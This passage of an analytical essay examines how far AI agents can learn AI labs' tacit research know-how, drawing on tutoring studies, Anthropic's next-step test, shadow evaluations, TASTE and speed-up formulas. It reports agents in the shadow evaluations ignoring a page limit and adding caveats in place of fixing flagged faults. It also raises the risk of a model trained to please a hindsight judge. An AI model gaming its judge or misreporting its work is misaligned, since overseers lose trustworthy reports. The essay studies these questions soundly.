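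These results are good, but the grades probably don't measure everything that makes a teacher good. GPT-4o with no guide scored almost exactly as well as the expert teachers. Eight experienced tutors regraded a sample, and their grades matched GPT-4o's fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). Most of the advantage over the experts' guide came from sounding caring, and about 60% of participants' replies in the best group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". With general advice from two college websites, GPT-4o got about the same overall grade as with the guide based on the conversations, although its replies were less useful.

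Even so, the study shows why an expert's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it can't be put into words. The rule "start by acknowledging the child's effort" is easy to state, but the experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as one of many options. GPT-4o found from the experts' replies that it deserved its own step. In the terms used for sorting a lab's know-how, this was recoverable, though it might have looked strictly tacit to someone who had only interviewed the teachers. Recovering it required a capable enough model. When Cho and colleagues tried a weaker one, Claude 3 Haiku, its guides did not improve its replies. With GPT-4o, one to three conversations were too few to beat the experts reliably, and beyond a certain number, more conversations stopped helping.

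The model also had an expert's and a novice's reply to the same mistake, which made the difference easier to see. Most of a lab's records don't come in such pairs, but when a researcher overrules an agent, the transcript contains both the agent's choice and hers. If labs keep these transcripts, they will accumulate a lot of material like the tutoring data, although research is a harder subject and the researcher isn't always right.

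A lab could also have an agent interview its staff. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that asks employees about a table of data, follows up their suggestions about whom to ask next, and assembles a description. In 864 trials with language models playing the employees, the agent recovered everything 94.9% of the time. The researchers had given these models the facts, so the trials didn't test whether the agent could recover knowledge that people can't put into words.

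### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic has tested models on decisions that its own researchers made. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session it found a moment when the researcher pursued a direction that sent the work off course for a while, for a total of 129 moments. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

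Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of the 129 moments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%, or about 17 more moments.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a model could win some of these comparisons just by suggesting something different. A score of 50% therefore doesn't show that a model's judgement equals a researcher's. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge didn't simply favour Claude's style, but also that the models seldom improve on a researcher's good decisions.

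Imagine a session made up only of detours and strong moves, in which a model beats the researcher at 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moves. If a fraction p of the moments are detours, the model wins overall only when

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5,

which requires p to be above about 0.68. A model like this would make a good second opinion for a researcher who was stuck, but putting it in charge would improve the session only if she was going wrong more than two thirds of the time.

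Hindsight can also bias the judge. If its input includes the fact that a faulty data file caused the crash, it may rate a lucky guess about data files above a more sensible first check. The judge also can't determine what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion. The improvement from one model to the next is more convincing than either model's percentage, because both were tested on the same moments.

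Anthropic doesn't say that it trained the models on past sessions like these, so the improvement may have come entirely from better general training. It suggests that machines can acquire some research judgement, but doesn't show that they can learn it from records. A lab could use the same method for training, though, by rewarding a model whenever a judge with hindsight prefers its suggestion. Researchers produce new sessions every day, so the lab would have plenty of examples. But the model might learn to please the judge, so some of the training would need to use real results.

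### Where agents' judgement fell short

Agents did much worse when they had to decide the course of a whole project. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model for tables was prepared to handle.

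Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, additional credit for chips, and web access. The authors scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' early ideas.

But the agents abandoned their best ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. Both agents then spent days polishing weak findings and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They had AI reviewers, including copies of themselves, which pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the reviews mixed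 serious faults with minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that an AI had done the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and the new run failed in nearly all the same ways.

A smaller part of research judgement is telling a promising proposal from a weak one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers first scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences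 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, November 2026) and found that Astra scored below chance and two others scored near chance.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers' lead also comes partly from their discussions, which the models didn't have. Before discussing the proposals, researchers who had seen the same ones agreed only 53% of the time. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whose judgement was right.

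Among confident researchers, agreement with people outside their discussion rose from 59% to 68% after they talked. The sample was small, and some of the rise came from correcting misreadings. But if talking about a proposal for a few minutes brings researchers closer even to people who weren't in the conversation, they must be able to put part of their judgement into words.

Neither the shadow evaluations nor the main TASTE test gave the AI systems a lab's records, so they can't show how much records would help. Records might have helped a good deal in the shadow evaluations. The authors had spent months on the same questions, and the agents started from similar ideas. The authors' notes presumably show which of those ideas failed and how much testing it took to find out. An agent with those notes would have much of the answer, so a fairer test would use notes from the authors' earlier projects.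 The agents also left part of their budget unused and ignored the page limit, and it isn't obvious that records would have changed either behaviour.

In a small experiment in TASTE, Baig and colleagues showed some of the models examples of researchers' earlier preferences along with the written scoring guide. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 48% to 54% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%, but either change could be due to chance. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. So a model given a record of preferences can learn about the people instead of the research, especially if the record leaves out their reasons and how the projects turned out.

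*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature from up to 2025, then compared them with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models found the topics that researchers went on to study but rarely the concrete approaches. Since a proposal that matches no human paper could be original, experts also compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

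The best models now do better than experts when the problem is fixed and the results are scored. *TasteVal* (2026), from P-Zero Research, tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results on eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. It measures how much compute the experiments need, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half as much compute has a multiplier of 2. At least two of the study's 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

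Anthropic reported a similar result in April 2026. It asked a team of agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

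The agents in these tests got frequent feedback from a score, while those in the shadow evaluations had only reviews that they couldn't use effectively. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing score and that labs could train agents against it. The agents' own reviewer correctly never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

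### Learning during a project

Timothy B. Lee objects that models form hardly any implicit knowledge after training, so even one with good general judgement might not get wiser as a project goes on. This objection would apply even if the model could read every record in the lab. Lee compares an agent to an office where a different temporary worker arrives each Monday and relies on the last one's notes, so the office loses any hunch the notes leave out. He grants that agents read quickly enough to leave very detailed notes and get through hundreds of handovers in the time a person needs for one.

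One reply is that models already learn a good deal during a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must discover by playing. When it launched, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. It also needed no more moves than people did. According to R&D World, it scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

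The difference between the two scores partly supports Lee, because the notes evidently left out something useful. But the software could preserve what they left out. If the hidden reasoning consists of text, as it usually does in such models, the model had already put the missing part into words and hadn't copied it into the notes. However, learning the rules of a game is much easier than developing a feel for a research field over several years, and a player soon finds out whether a guess about the rules was right.

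Better memory systems can reduce the loss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an alternative to the kind of summary that led Claude Code to undo Patel's optimisation. The model keeps notes throughout a long job and can search its earlier messages and test results for anything the notes omit. This helps a lot with stated facts and reasons. It helps less with a pattern that someone would see only by considering a hundred old experiments together, unless the model decides to reread them.

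A lab can also train the model further. One of Lee's readers commented that a model does no better on your task than your written instructions allow, unless the task becomes part of the next model's training. A frontier lab can train the next model on its own tasks and on several years of its researchers' decisions and their results. No researcher has seen more than a small part of this material. The model would still learn in batches, perhaps months after the events, but a lab that releases several models a year could keep the delay fairly short.

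It's less clear how far such training would carry over to new kinds of decision. The TASTE author who replied to critics thinks that models would already be much stronger if practice on one hard-to-score research task transferred well to others. He expects labs to build tests of judgement mainly where results are easy to score, and is unsure how much that will improve judgement elsewhere. The records are also biased towards decisions that are easy to score, with many about debugging and very few about which direction to take. Further training is therefore likely to help most with the choices that researchers already find easiest to hand over.

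## How to estimate how much of the barrier internal access removes

Nobody has published an estimate of how much faster AI agents work when they can read a lab's records. To measure the difference, a lab would have to withhold useful records from some of its agents, and it has no commercial reason to do that. The figures that labs publish mix the effect of access with the effect of a better model. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

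Seeing a lab's private data doesn't settle the question either. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a lot of other unpublished data. In its assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. In July, two METR researchers (2026) had said that labs could release many more useful facts about AI's effect on their research, and pointed to a wish list in a paper they had co-written.

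Even with perfect data, the share of a lab's know-how that is tacit depends on what counts as one item. Suppose a project needs 40 items of know-how that no public source states, and two of them are strictly tacit. The tacit share is then 5%. But if 24 of the items are groups of ten settings, counting each setting separately lowers the share to below 1%, although the know-how is the same. A simple count also gives the location of a file as much weight as a judgement on which a whole training run depends.

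Delay is a better unit, with each item weighted by the extra time a project takes because the reader lacks it. Splitting an item into ten parts also splits its delay, so the total stays the same.

### Pricing the missing items

An estimate for one project could go like this:

1. List the decisions that affected the result, including decisions to leave something alone.
2. Sort each decision by the kind of know-how it needs: published, recorded, recoverable, unrecorded but sayable, or strictly tacit.
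3. For each item the reader lacks, find the cheapest way to get it: reading, inferring it from traces, asking staff or repeating the experiment.
4. Add up the delays, once for a reader outside the lab and once for a reader inside.

If dᵢ is the delay from item i when the reader gets it in the cheapest available way, the share of the barrier that internal access removes is

1 − (sum of dᵢ inside the lab) / (sum of dᵢ outside it).

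The table applies this to the 40 items. All the numbers are invented, and the last three columns give total days of delay.

| Kind of know-how | Items | Outsider | Agent with records | Agent with records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, and small experiments would reveal it | 24 | 48 | 6 | 6 |
| Recorded, but only a full-scale run would reveal it | 1 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Recoverable | 8 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
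| Unrecorded but sayable | 5 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Strictly tacit | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 192 | 75 | 56 |

Here the records remove 61% of the outsider's delay, and access to staff raises this to 71%. The two strictly tacit items are only 5% of the list but cause 53% of the delay that remains for an agent with the records.

The estimate depends mostly on the few items with the longest delays. Without the one lesson from a full-scale run, the records would remove 44% of the delay instead of 61%. If each strictly tacit item took 60 days to learn instead of 20, they would remove 43%. Anyone making a real estimate should therefore focus mainly on those few items rather than on whether the list has 40 items or 60.

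An estimate of how long an agent takes to read internal records should include its mistakes. An agent that finds the right record half the time, and can tell when it has failed, needs about twice as long on average as one that always finds it. If it can't tell, the estimate should also include the time lost by acting on the wrong record. The loss is harder to estimate when the agent doesn't know that it lacks something, such as the unwritten agreement to leave a test set alone, because it won't ask about it. In that example, the expected loss is the probability that the agent spoils the test set, multiplied by the time needed to make a new one.

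Adding the delays also assumes that the gaps hold up the project one after another. If agents can work on several gaps at once, the longest chain of dependent gaps determines the total delay.

The hardest step is making the list, because people forget what they know. A lab could start from the corrections researchers made in its agent transcripts, though these would miss any knowledge the researchers included in their original requests.

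### When missing know-how becomes a compute cost

An agent that can't find a good learning rate in the records can try 20 rates and keep the best. The compute it needs to make up for the missing know-how is the number of trials multiplied by the compute per trial. Strictly tacit know-how can also be measured in compute if an agent can acquire it by practising.

Small trials take far less computing than a full run, because the computing required to train a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text takes about a hundredth of the computing, so a lab can run 100 such trials with the computing needed for one full run. With a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the text, it can run 10,000.

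These prices are useful only if the small model behaves like the large one. Marin's trials went smoothly, but the trouble appeared in the main run. When a problem appears only at full scale, each trial costs as much as a full run, or at least as much as restarting from a saved copy and training until the problem returns. Each trial also takes weeks or months, and adding more agents doesn't shorten it. A lab's records are most valuable here, since one page about an old run can replace an experiment that hardly anyone could afford to repeat.

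Sometimes a larger run fails in a way nobody has seen before. The staff can't explain such a failure from memory or from the records, so human researchers would have to run the same experiments as the agents. These failures slow progress but give people no advantage over AI, so an estimate of the tacit barrier should leave them out.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses a related problem, which is that some new algorithms work better in models trained with more compute and data. If training compute stopped growing, algorithms might improve only half as fast, and Forethought thinks this could plausibly prevent AI-driven research from speeding up on its own. It classes this as a shortage of compute rather than data, for much the same reason that a lesson visible only at full scale counts as a compute requirement.

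### How the remaining human work limits the speed-up

The method so far estimates the delay to one project. To see what access does to the pace of research, let s again be the share of the work that people still have to do, measured by the time it took before AI, and let k be how many times faster agents do the rest. A project that used to take one year now takes s + (1 − s)/k years, so

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

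The numbers in this example are invented. If agents are 10 times faster at their part and people still do 30% of the work (s = 0.3), the speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. If two thirds of the people's work is looking things up in records that the agents can't open, giving the agents access cuts s to 0.1 and raises the speed-up to 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Making the agents 100 times faster without that access would raise it only to about 3.3. But if the people's 30% is all judgement that no record contains, access to the records leaves the speed-up at 2.7.

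The formula assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another. Every project needs the same amount of each kind of work, and a lab can't make up for poor planning by running more experiments. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, presents an economic model that relaxes this assumption. Rewritten with s and k, his equation for a fixed research budget gives

speed-up = [s + (1 − s)k^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ),

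where k is now how much more work a dollar buys from AI than from people, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strong the bottlenecks are. With ρ = 1, tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and the equation reduces to the simpler formula. With ρ = 0.5, the speed-ups in the example become 3.7 and 6.8 instead of 2.7 and 5.3. Cutting s still helps a lot, but the part that people do is less of a limit.

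A lab could estimate s from how its researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks this automatically. Today's timesheets would overstate s, however, because the agents' part of the work has already shrunk. With s = 0.1 and k = 10, people's work takes 0.1 years out of a project's 0.19, or 53% of its length, even though it was only 10% of the work before AI. If f is the share of a project's length that people's work takes now, then

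s = f/(f + k(1 − f)).

A lab whose projects spend half their time waiting for people may therefore have automated most of the original work.

### How much work is left for people

Anthropic argues that s is already small. It says that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." Agents are good at this. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, and expects each researcher to steer far more work than before even if Claude never develops good research taste. With s = 0.05 and k = 10, the formula gives a speed-up of 6.9.

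Someone still has to choose what to scale up and decide whether the fix really worked, and a bad choice can waste everything the agents do afterwards. People's part can also grow. At Anthropic, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review had become a bottleneck. If agents write more code than people would to get the same result, people have more to review and s goes up. Claude's reviews reduce s only to the extent that people trust them enough to skip their own.

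Forethought expects missing data to delay the automation of AI research, perhaps significantly. Labs have many examples of code but far fewer of good research taste. If models don't transfer what they learn from one research task to another, a lab may have to create training data for most parts of the work, for example by recording researchers' screens or building many practice tasks. Forethought's main reason for optimism is that labs do the research themselves. A lab can watch an agent fail at a real task, work out why, and ask its researchers to help write demonstrations and tests.

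Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax" that could limit the value of internal records. Models understand the Transformer well because they have learned from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. A technique that a lab invented last month might have only one design document and a few experiments. A person could learn it from those, but current training methods need many varied examples, so even clearly written know-how might not be enough to train a model. The lab can have AI generate the examples, though this takes extra resources. An agent can also keep the document in its context while it works, which Forethought considers a much more efficient way to learn than training. For very new know-how, an estimate should use the time an agent needs to become competent, which may be much longer than the time it needs to read the document.

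According to Forethought, the tax won't stop progress from accelerating because it makes each advance harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months without the tax. If the tax makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

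That estimate covers only the period after AI systems match human researchers at AI research. The tacit barrier matters mostly before then, and Forethought sets no upper limit on the delay in that earlier period. The estimate also assumes a constant proportion. If later techniques were less and less like anything in the training data, the tax might rise from 50% to 200% and then 500%, and every step would take 18 months. Forethought expects labs to escape the tax eventually by developing models that learn from fewer examples.

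Others expect the remaining human share to dominate. Jones supports this view with a model in which the benefit of better AI shrinks as AI improves. Making AI 1% more productive at the tasks it already does raises the rate of progress by 1% multiplied by AI's share of research spending. In the strict version of the example, with s = 0.3 and k = 10, that share is 19%, so the gain is 0.19%. As k rises, AI's part of the work gets cheaper and the gain shrinks further, unless AI also takes over new tasks.

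*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this objection to a well-known forecast of rapid automation. The forecast first estimates how long each milestone would take without AI's help, then how much AI will accelerate the work, so it depends on AI speeding up every important part of the work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is one kind of labour among several and experiments also need computing power. Epoch AI adds that even a huge supply of agents is useful only if the lab can divide work among them and combine the results, though it thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the bigger limit.

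Recent forecasts based on small gains may have been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. But METR's result depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. We also can't tell from the pace so far how much of people's remaining work is supplying information. If much of it is, access to records will shrink the human share and move the limit that Jones describes. If the work is mostly judgement, that limit will stay until models acquire the judgement some other way.

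### An experiment with withheld records

A lab could measure the effect of internal access by giving the same agents the same tasks with different amounts of information. Chan and colleagues suggest a related experiment that compares people, AI systems and mixed teams, with rules set in advance for how people may help, for example by providing context. The lab would also need to vary the records it provides.

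The tasks should come from the lab's own recent projects, and the agents' training data must end before those projects began. Otherwise an agent might remember the answer in every condition. For each task, the lab would make a copy of its archive from the day the original work started, so that the solution isn't in the files. All the agents would get the code they need to run experiments, and the same time and computing power, under four conditions:

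- **Withheld:** public sources and the working code only.
- **Partly supplied:** code history, configuration files, logs and experiment trackers as well.
- **Fully supplied:** documents, incident reports, chat messages and old agent transcripts as well.
- **Records and staff:** everything, plus employees who answer the agent's questions but don't volunteer advice or do any of the work.

Using the same tasks throughout avoids a weakness of RECLAIM's tiers, which contain different papers. The lab would measure how often the agents succeed and how much time and compute they need to match the original team's result. Some tasks should be open-ended, because an experiment made up only of crashes with clear fixes would measure only debugging. Researchers would grade the open-ended results without knowing which agent produced them. The lab would also log every question the agents ask staff, and note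 whether the answer was a pointer to an existing record, a fact that no record contained, or a judgement about the case.

This wouldn't need to be a huge project. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the lab would need about 97 separate tasks per condition, and probably fewer if every condition uses the same ones. At an hour of staff time per task, this would take one employee less than three weeks. The lab should also give the full records to some experienced engineers who have just joined, to check whether a skilled person could do the tasks from those records.

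| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents do as well without the records | The tasks need little internal know-how, or agents rediscover it by experiment |
| Code history and trackers bring most of the gain | Agents can read or infer the know-how from settings and results |
| Documents and messages bring most of the gain | Agents need the reasons that people wrote down |
| Staff add a lot, mainly by pointing to records | The agents are searching badly |
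| Staff add a lot, mainly by supplying facts | The know-how is sayable, and the lab could record it |
| Staff add a lot, mainly by judging the case | People have judgement that the agents haven't learned from the records |
| Nothing helps much | The agents can't use the information, or the know-how is strictly tacit |

The computing bill would help to interpret the first result. If an agent succeeds without records but runs 500 extra experiments, it was missing something and had to find it by experiment. The new engineers would help to interpret the last result. If they succeed with the same files, the agents probably failed because they read the files poorly. If the engineers also fail, but succeed after working with the team for several months, strictly tacit know-how is the best explanation, although they might also have picked up facts that nobody thought to mention.

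A lab might run this experiment and keep the results private. A rival could learn from them which records are worth stealing or which employees are worth hiring, and the tasks themselves could reveal unreleased work. Chan and colleagues point out that a large advantage for mixed teams could undermine companies' marketing of their agents, while strong results for AI alone could worry the public about unemployment or a loss of control. They suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with auditors or governments. An outside evaluator could also publish only ratios, such as how long agents took with full records compared with none, without describing the tasks.
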